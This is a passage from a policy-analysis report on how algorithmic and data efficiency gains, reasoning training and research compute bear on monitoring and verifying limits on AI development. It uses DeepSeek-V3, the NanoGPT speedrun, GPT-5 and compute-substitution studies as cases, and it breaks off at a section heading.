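### DeepSeek-V3 and the test of which gains need scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) at the University of Chicago examined the same question one innovation at a time in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, starting with estimates from published papers. The innovations they classed as needing scale had the largest gains: 20× to 50× for the Transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture of experts, a design that splits a model into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Those they classed as working at any scale, such as layer normalization and rotary embeddings, gave about 1.7× each. In *How fast can algorithms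 advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, one of the researchers (Josephson, 2025) credits innovations that need scale with perhaps 99% of the historical gain, though nearly all of those innovations were the Transformer and its offshoots.

The group then trained small models with and without some of these changes. A figure below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Expected to need scale? | Gain at about 50 million weights | Gain at about 110 million weights |
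|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Yes | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Yes | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalization | No | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings | No | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | No | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sanderson and colleagues read this as support for their classification, and the first two rows do move in the direction it predicts, though neither change became useful. The bottom row is harder to reconcile with the classification, because the combined gain from changes that should work at any scale fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. They also stopped every run after 50,000 steps, while full training takes about 600,000. Two model sizes this close together aren't enough to determine which innovations need scale, but the results do show that a small test can either understate or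 overstate the gain at a larger size.

Their main real-world case is DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from December 2024 that has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million hours on H800s, a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Meta reported 30.84 million H100 hours, about eleven times as many, for Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or worse.

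Most of the saving probably comes from the mixture of experts. Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for each token, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, which would explain the whole difference if the two models trained on similar amounts of text. But DeepSeek also used faster 8-bit arithmetic and other improvements, and estimates of the gain from mixture of experts alone vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues settled on 2× and treated it as independent of scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two studies. One found a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other found 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain grew with compute.

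DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The company said this excluded earlier research and test runs, so it doesn't cover everything a rival starting from nothing would have to spend. It does match the part an outsider might have seen, the final run, which used a cluster of 2,048 chips for about two months. If those chips drew as much power as H100s, the cluster used roughly 2.5 megawatts before cooling, a tenth of the power of the 20,000-chip cluster that Sastry and colleagues used to show that compute is detectable. A satellite analyst could easily have missed the site where DeepSeek achieved what looks like a scale-dependent gain.

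### The case for better data

The switch to Transformers can't explain much of the progress since 2023, because every serious developer had already made it by then. Anson Ho was struck by how similar the algorithms behind GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 look. If efficiency had improved 10× a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between them.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that forecasters have credited algorithms with gains that came from better training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but scores far higher on tests. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's included huge amounts of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions generated by other AI models. Developers also buy questions and worked answers from doctors, scientists and other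 experts. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each have revenue of about $1 billion a year.

Millidge suggested testing this by training old and new model designs on old and new data. Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one was equivalent to using 12.0× as much compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was equivalent to using 3.7× as much. The combined gain over the six years was about 15× (1.57× a year), which is less than the two gains multiplied together, so these gains overlapped too.

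This is consistent with the finding about Transformers, because the two experiments measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues measured the loss on a fixed body of text, and training on mathematics problems does little to help a model predict ordinary web pages. Patel and Han measured test scores, which targeted data can raise a lot. One of Gundlach's coauthors made a similar point in reply to Millidge, and added that the Gundlach paper doesn't show the contribution of data to capabilities. Test scores matter more to a monitor worried about what a rival's model can do, although better scores partly reflect training aimed at the tests.

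It is unclear whether the data gains persist at scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for low-quality data, while large models can tolerate almost any data. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped small runs but became harmful as compute grew, until the best policy was not to filter at all. If that holds generally, filtering helps less as scale increases, which favors the small projects that a monitor is least likely to see. Expert-written material may behave differently, but Patel and Han did not test it or synthetic data.

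Byrnes tries to fit all of this into one account, with the warning that he is no expert on training language models. He divides progress into five kinds:

- Improvements to the core learning algorithm, which he puts at under 10× since 2018, leaving aside the Transformer itself.
- Methods that let models handle long texts. Byrnes considers these important but can't put a number on them.
- Optimizations for particular hardware, which can save a lot at first but soon hit a ceiling, since no chip can be more than 100% busy.
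- Better data, including data generated by other models.
- Changes such as reasoning at length, which give models new abilities and don't fit on a scale of efficiency.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a program that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He splits the 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimizations and 8× from data. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. Excluding hardware, they multiply to 100× over seven years, or about 1.9× a year.

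Some of the measured gains may also depend on a larger model existing first, because distillation trains a smaller "student" model to copy a "teacher". DistilBERT, an early student that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of more than 30× for the student alone, but training both models took 103% of the teacher's training compute. DeepSeek-V3 also learned some of its reasoning from another of the company's models, DeepSeek-R1. A project without access to a suitable teacher has to train one, so it may need much more compute than training the student alone would take.

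### What eight chips can find

Public speed contests show progress made on hardware that nobody could detect from outside. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a model with 124 million weights to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

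That is about 6.5× a year, faster than most estimates for the whole field. But the contest started from a 2019-style model, and contestants could adopt many methods that others had developed since. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) therefore spreads the gain over 2019 to 2026 and gets 1.6× a year, with the data held fixed. Nearly all of the gain came from doing less arithmetic, and only about 1.1× from using the chips better. Gundlach finds the rate suspiciously close to the 1.58× a year that the LSTM and Transformer experiments imply at 10¹⁸ FLOP. But for 2019 to 2023, the years that both methods cover, the contest implies a gain of 6.8× and the experiments 2.9×.

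Keller Jordan, the contest's founder, has acknowledged that some of these tricks work only at the contest's scale. METR warns that training a model with 124 million weights probably differs a lot from training one with 100 billion. Still, the gains looked similar when contestants applied the tricks to a model with 1.5 billion weights, and Muon, an optimizer that came out of the contest, has since helped developers train far larger language models.

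*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the improvements behind one run of records in 2025 had appeared only in the contest's own code, so reading research papers would not have been enough to keep up. The contestants published that code, which a secret laboratory would not do.

Searching for an efficiency gain can take more hardware than a single training run. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI coding agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer and a few settings. They made about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 hours on H200 chips, equivalent to about 42 chips running continuously for the two weeks. The best result cut the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%.

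### What a monitor should make of each explanation

Gains that work at any scale leave no physical sign, and a project can develop them on a handful of chips. But they have been small. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, they totaled less than 10× over about a decade. One secret improvement might double efficiency. A few together could still cancel a four-to-one lead in compute, so they matter most when two rivals are close.

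Scale-dependent gains make a limit on training compute more effective. Using an earlier version of the same experiments, Forethought calculated that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew along its historical path, but would have doubled about every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At the slower rate, inspectors would have to lower their limit roughly half as often. Most of the progress at that rate also comes from the switch to Transformers, which was a one-time gain.

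But a compute limit can hold back only the gains that appear above it. If a treaty capped training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could still use all the gains in the 3,360× estimate, which applies at about a hundredth of that compute. Nobody knows whether the gains above the cap would include another change as large as the Transformer. If compute keeps growing instead, Forethought argues, suppressing research is unlikely to work for long. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by so much that someone would notice.

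If data is the main source of efficiency gains, chip counts don't capture most of the difference between two developers with similar hardware. The signs of that difference are commercial, such as contracts with data suppliers and job offers to doctors and mathematicians to write examples. A hidden project can avoid leaving these signs by downloading public datasets or stealing private ones.

To the extent that followers catch up faster by distilling other developers' models, the monitor needs to know whose models a project can query. The catch-up rates come from years when anyone could query many of the best models over the internet. A project without access to them would probably catch up more slowly than those rates suggest, and so would every other follower if the leading laboratories kept their strongest models private.

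## Capability gained after pre-training, on hardware already in place

A developer with no stronger model to copy can still improve the one it has. After pre-training, the developer can train the model on problems with known answers, have it write out more steps before it answers, and connect it to tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. All of this can run on the chips already used for pre-training or for answering customers' questions, so the developer doesn't need a new data center.

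Developers were making such gains before reasoning models existed. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed techniques such as better prompts, tool use and picking the best of several answers. On the tests it suited, a single technique typically raised scores as much as training with 5 to 30 times more compute would have. Many helped with only a narrow range of tasks.

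### One round of reasoning training

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. To make such a model, a developer typically starts with a pre-trained one, trains it on worked examples of reasoning, and then runs a reinforcement learning loop. In a common version, each round goes like this:

1. The developer picks a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a math question or a coding task with tests.
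2. The model writes several attempts, say eight. Each is a long stretch of working followed by an answer, and they differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
3. The program scores each attempt, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The training software subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
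5. The software adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the positive attempts slightly more likely and those in the negative attempts slightly less likely.
6. The updated model moves on to the next problem.

Habits such as checking a result become more common without anyone showing the model which steps were good, because attempts that include them succeed more often. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, and these take time to write and test.

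The attempts can also include tool use. *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 17.7% with tools on a hard test covering 100 subjects, over three percentage points higher than without them. Developers can also improve the software that connects a model to its tools, which involves no training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a new model and an update to this software together made tasks on a web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times as fast.

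### What the first reasoning models gained

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o, the model that o1 was probably built on, would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models at different levels of pre-training compute, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's. The result was about 9× on a set of PhD-level science questions. Across three tests and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, it ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. The reasoning models had most likely taken less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from.

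Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet lets users switch extended thinking off, so the gain from training could be measured separately from the gain from longer thinking. The two contributed about equally. Since the gains multiply, a total of 10× would mean roughly 3× from each. But extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so the developer has to spend extra compute on that half of the gain every time someone uses it.

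Ho and Berg call these estimates highly uncertain. They had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. Their curve also leaves out improvements in pre-training methods between successive GPT models, so it overstates the effect of compute, which probably makes the gain from reasoning look too small.

The gain also depends heavily on the task. About 10% of the benchmarks checked showed essentially no improvement, and scores barely rose on tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photo was taken. Mathematics and programming gained most, probably because a program can check the answers. This is a concern for anyone monitoring AI for cyberattack risks, because a program can also check whether an attack worked.

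*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects that such gains don't fit on a scale of efficiency, and Ho and Berg partly concede this. When the estimated gain is very large, the equivalent pre-training run couldn't be done, because there isn't enough text to train on.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* also found faster progress on a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. Reasoning training probably contributed, but it can't explain the whole speedup, which began five months before o1 came out.

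### A better model from a smaller run

GPT-5 shows how these gains can mislead someone who tracks the size of training runs. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, and still beat it at many useful tasks such as coding and search.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to how little compute developers had previously used for post-training. Most had used about 100 times as much for pre-training. At that ratio, tripling post-training adds about 2% to the total, while tripling pre-training nearly triples it. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training had become at least as useful as tripling pre-training. Epoch AI gives the hypothetical example of a model that costs $200 million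 to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would give equal performance.

OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But a larger model needs more time and compute for its practice attempts, and OpenAI would also have needed more experiments and training problems. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

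Although the final run got smaller, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments as well as final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. An analyst who compared only the final runs would have concluded that OpenAI was scaling back.

In the same article, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. That forecast appears to have been correct. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model in September 2026 and said it came from the company's largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. The size of the increase is unclear because the number of chips isn't enough to calculate how many FLOP they performed.

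Epoch AI had left open whether the growth would come from pre-training or reinforcement learning. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the 100,000 chips were for pre-training, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, Lü Qian's (2026) article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Why a limit on one training run misses these gains

Suppose a rule bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses another 20% of that amount for reasoning training, so the total is 9.6 × 10²⁵ and the model is legal. If reasoning training helps as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, the model does as well on math tests as an older kind of model pre-trained with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eight times the limit. Part of that gain appears only when the model generates long reasoning after training has ended, so a rule about training doesn't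 cover that part.

Regulators could write the rule to count all the compute that went into a model, including later rounds of reinforcement learning. They would then have to decide what else to include. Epoch AI asks, for instance, whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train the larger model that generated its training data. An inspector could check such a total only with the developer's records.

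A limit on each run also leaves a developer free to do many smaller runs. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site at the time could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. Each would use less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer could use them to test new methods.

Even the largest run may occupy only a small part of a company's hardware. If GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 chips were Nvidia GB200s, they were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. OpenAI was already using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

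### Development that looks like customer service

During reinforcement learning, a model writes practice attempts the same way it answers paying customers, so the chips do the same kind of arithmetic and give off the same heat. Pre-training is easier to recognize because the chips have to exchange data constantly, which favors one large, tightly connected cluster. Practice attempts don't depend on one another, so a developer can spread them over several ordinary sites, collect the text and scores, and periodically send out updated weights.

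Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). If training fills the hours when fewer people use AI, a site's power use could stay nearly level all day, which would hide the daily rhythm a monitor might use to recognize customer service. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia, which is meant to serve users, could likewise generate practice attempts overnight without looking any different from above.

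American export controls had a version of this problem. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, warned in 2025 that the rules were written when inference played little part in developing frontier models. The rules mostly exempted Nvidia's H20, which is slow at training but, by IFP's figures, 20% faster than an H100 at inference. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s. IFP pointed out that developers now use such chips for reinforcement learning and for generating training data.

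The usual unit for counting chips, the H100-equivalent, also obscures this. An H20 has only about 0.15 of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, so the whole order would count as roughly 195,000 H100-equivalents. But by IFP's comparison, it would match more than 1.5 million H100s for inference. The H100-equivalent count is more accurate for the step that updates the weights, where raw arithmetic speed matters more.

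Epoch AI now has a separate index for inference that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

### How much compute these methods use now

Developers could at first scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute because they had done so little of it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would reach 10% after four months and 100% after eight. The first increase would take extra compute equal to 9% of pre-training compute, and the second would take another 90%. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* predicted that reasoning training might catch up with total training compute within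 a year, and that its growth would then slow to about 4× a year, the rate for training compute as a whole. From then on, a developer with more chips can do more reinforcement learning, just as it can do more pre-training.

Long thinking also uses more chip time. If each answer requires 20 times as many tokens, a fleet of chips that could handle 20 million requests a day can handle only about a million. A hidden project that needs a few hundred very good answers can easily work within this limit. A government that wants thousands of AI agents working around the clock needs a large stock of chips, which is harder to hide.

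Developers split their compute between these uses in very different ways. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* covers Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai:

| Developer | Period | Research and training compute | Inference compute | Share for research and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
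| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Anthropic figures come from press reports and are less certain than the others, which come from stock market filings. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025, down from a larger share in 2024. That drop doesn't suggest that reasoning training was taking compute away from customers, and Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* had predicted little change in the balance.

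The public figures for 2026 are mostly totals. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than its compute bill for all of 2025. That sum includes more than the cost of serving customers, as the research firm Sacra notes, so it doesn't show how much went to development. The share spent on post-training is even harder to find. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho found too little public data on post-training compute to work out a reliable trend.

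A monitor who can't see how a developer splits its compute has to allow for the split changing. Half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100-equivalents. The company could have moved much of the compute that served its customers to reinforcement learning, though it would have had to turn customers away. However, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may not control the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to its models, and so may be unable to reassign them to research.

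## How much computing power it takes to invent better algorithms

Developers spend most of their research compute budget on work that never becomes a released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to trial runs, generating training data, basic research and unreleased models. Trial runs probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

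Whether all this experimenting is necessary matters for monitoring. If developing good methods requires large clusters, monitors could detect the research by the hardware it uses, and limiting chips would also slow algorithmic progress. If a few chips are enough, a hidden project can keep improving its methods in an ordinary office building.

### What 36 inventions cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who works at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier models in each series. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP of every training run described in the original paper and noted the combined speed of the chips used.

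The Transformer's inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Their runs, including tests of design variations, add up to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, could in theory repeat all these runs in 11 hours.

Nine of the innovations took almost no FLOP to develop. Nearly all of these are faster ways to do a mathematically identical calculation, so researchers didn't have to train a full model to check them. But the researchers sometimes needed many chips at once. Developing one method for splitting a model across chips took hardware about as fast as 480 H100s.

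Among the other 27, the FLOP used to develop each new method grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware speed grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett then estimated that capping compute at either the amount used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of these innovations. The paper concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

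The catalog supports that conclusion better for older innovations than for recent ones. All eight innovations from 2024 took more compute than training GPT-2 did, and seven of them took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. The result for eight H100s also leaves out 13 innovations whose hardware is unknown, including ten of the 12 that took the most FLOP. But eight H100s running at full speed would perform 10²³ FLOP in about five months, so a cap on hardware would have delayed many of the expensive innovations without preventing them. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress.

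The data understate how much computing power it took to invent these methods. Papers mostly describe the experiments that worked, so failed attempts and early exploration are missing. Barnett counted only the compute used for the paper that introduced each method, although other researchers often used far more later to confirm that it worked in large models. The catalog also leaves out post-training and everything that closed laboratories did not publish.

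The catalog may have large gaps. The experiments behind all 36 innovations used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, or 1.5% of one 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Laboratories that use several times as much compute for research as for their final training runs are clearly doing a lot of research that the catalog doesn't contain.

But researchers may also be using more compute than they need, since those with plenty of chips have little reason to economize. Under a compute cap, they would run smaller tests, stop the unpromising ones sooner and look for ideas that suit small hardware. The catalog therefore gives a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed.

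### Why researchers run large tests

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas barely help small models but help large ones more. Training GPT-2 to reason, for example, would probably have looked like a waste of time.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage of alternative optimizers over AdamW, long the standard, shrinks as models grow. It compared AdamW with ten alternatives, many of which their inventors had advertised as up to twice as fast. Much of the advertised advantage came from poor tuning of AdamW. Adjusting a single setting in a widely copied AdamW recipe doubled its speed. With every optimizer carefully tuned, the best alternatives were up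 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT contest, was among them. A team that tested only the smallest models would expect to save about 29% of its compute but would save only about 9% at the larger size.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about tiny models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, they argue that small tests mislead mainly because researchers don't tune the models enough. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they could not find a reliable scaling law. With 256 combinations, they found an accurate one using models of 4 million to 34 million weights. The smallest of these train in under an hour on one GPU.

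They tested the approach on whether a Transformer should rescale its signals before or after each layer, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Using models with at most 134 million weights, they recovered the accepted answer, which is to rescale before each layer, with about as much computing power as a handful of runs with a billion weights.

This is encouraging for a small project, but the researchers knew which answer to expect. When they fitted each design's curve separately and extended both far beyond the data, the worse design seemed to perform better. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend using judgment rather than relying purely on extrapolation. Their method also doesn't work for changes to the training data, which may account for much of the recent progress.

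Laboratories do much of their testing at intermediate scales. Josephson points out that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is probably enough computing power to show which scale-dependent ideas are promising, and far more than most independent researchers have.

### A model in which compute drives progress

If experiments limit the pace of research, slower growth in compute should slow algorithmic progress too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculated by how much in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes with 50% reliability. This horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

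In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is again training compute and A algorithmic efficiency. A improves according to this equation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After a while, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. The paper cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. At that value, tripling experiment compute every year makes algorithms improve about 2.8× a year. If experiment compute stops growing, algorithms keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

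Because training compute and experiment compute have grown together, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

They combined this with OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. In a version where extra compute brings diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

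The model rules out software-only acceleration by assumption, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. It treats compute as the only input to research, so adding researchers, whether human or AI, has no effect in the model. The historical data can't show whether that assumption is right. Compute, capability and OpenAI's staff all grew steadily, with staff growing at about 1.6× a year, so a model driven by researchers might fit the same record.

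In an appendix, the paper adds labor as a second input and finds that halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation gives labor a weight of 0.67, but the work it cites gives that weight to compute. With the weights corrected, the drop would be slightly closer to 50%. Neither version has been tested, because the slowdown has not begun. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

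### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

A project with few chips might compensate by hiring more or better researchers, who could choose their experiments more carefully. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. σ is the percentage by which a laboratory increases its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and plentiful labor can largely make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute eventually holds research back however many people work on it.

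The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, depends on what researchers need compute for. If any compute will do, σ is 2.58, which makes labor a good substitute. If research depends on experiments close in size to the largest training runs, σ is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

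| Data used | σ if any research compute counts | σ if only near-frontier experiments count |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different estimate of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two columns differ because of how prices moved. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories bought far more of it per researcher, as they would if they were substituting compute for researchers. But the largest training runs grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to a researcher's wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they needed those experiments.

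The data are too weak to choose between these accounts. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but if the true ratio changed over time, it could badly distort the −0.10 estimate. The 2.58 estimate is also fragile, since another way of calculating compute prices lowers it to just below 1.

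Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that near-frontier experiments are essential. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell sharply, yet algorithmic progress does not appear to have slowed. More efficient algorithms also let researchers run more experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Josephson calls the point about past progress fair, but thinks Forethought overlooks how large the leading laboratories' "small" experiments have become.

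Good judgment can save compute in small experiments. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), human experts and AI models designed experiments for eight research tasks, and the same coding agent ran them all on a single H100. The best AI model needed 2.3 times less compute than the best human attempts to reach the same results (interval 1.15 to 4.37). But the tasks give quick feedback, and none required a test on a large model. The saving was also in time on the same chip, which doesn't show that a researcher could do equally well with fewer chips.

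Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gave an intermediate estimate that 1% more experiment compute adds about 0.67% to effective research effort. They based it on the share of research budgets that laboratories spend on compute, and it holds only if markets are competitive. To get better evidence, they propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing what they discover. As of September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still judged the evidence mixed, since nobody knows whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs.

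### What a rival's experimental cluster reveals

Suppose a monitor learns that a rival has 1,000 H100s set aside for experiments. The chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days at full speed, or in roughly a month at realistic speeds. At realistic speeds, the rival could test an idea with 1% of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run about 12 times a year, or run many smaller tests. The chips would draw only about 1.25 megawatts before cooling, half as much as the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. An outsider would probably learn of such a cluster from purchase records or an informant rather than satellite images.

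A smaller research cluster also slows research by less than the chip count suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI development, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill's figure of 0.67 implies that quadrupling it yields about 2.5 times the research effort. By these estimates, a rival with equally good staff and a quarter of the leader's research compute would work at 40% to 50% of the leader's pace. If near-frontier experiments are essential, the rival would be slower still.

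The monitor also has to know whether the rival is inventing methods or copying them. A follower can skip many experiments because the leader has already shown what works. MiniMax, which put the largest share of its spending into final runs, had also collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude to train on, according to Anthropic. Z.ai was also a follower, but its share was close to OpenAI's, so Denain and Wu don't consider it established that followers put a larger share into final runs.

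A rival with only a few dozen chips may therefore still have new ideas for algorithms. The small cluster does suggest that it hasn't tested them at frontier scale, though it could have rented chips elsewhere or learned the results from someone who ran the tests.

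## What happens when AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips

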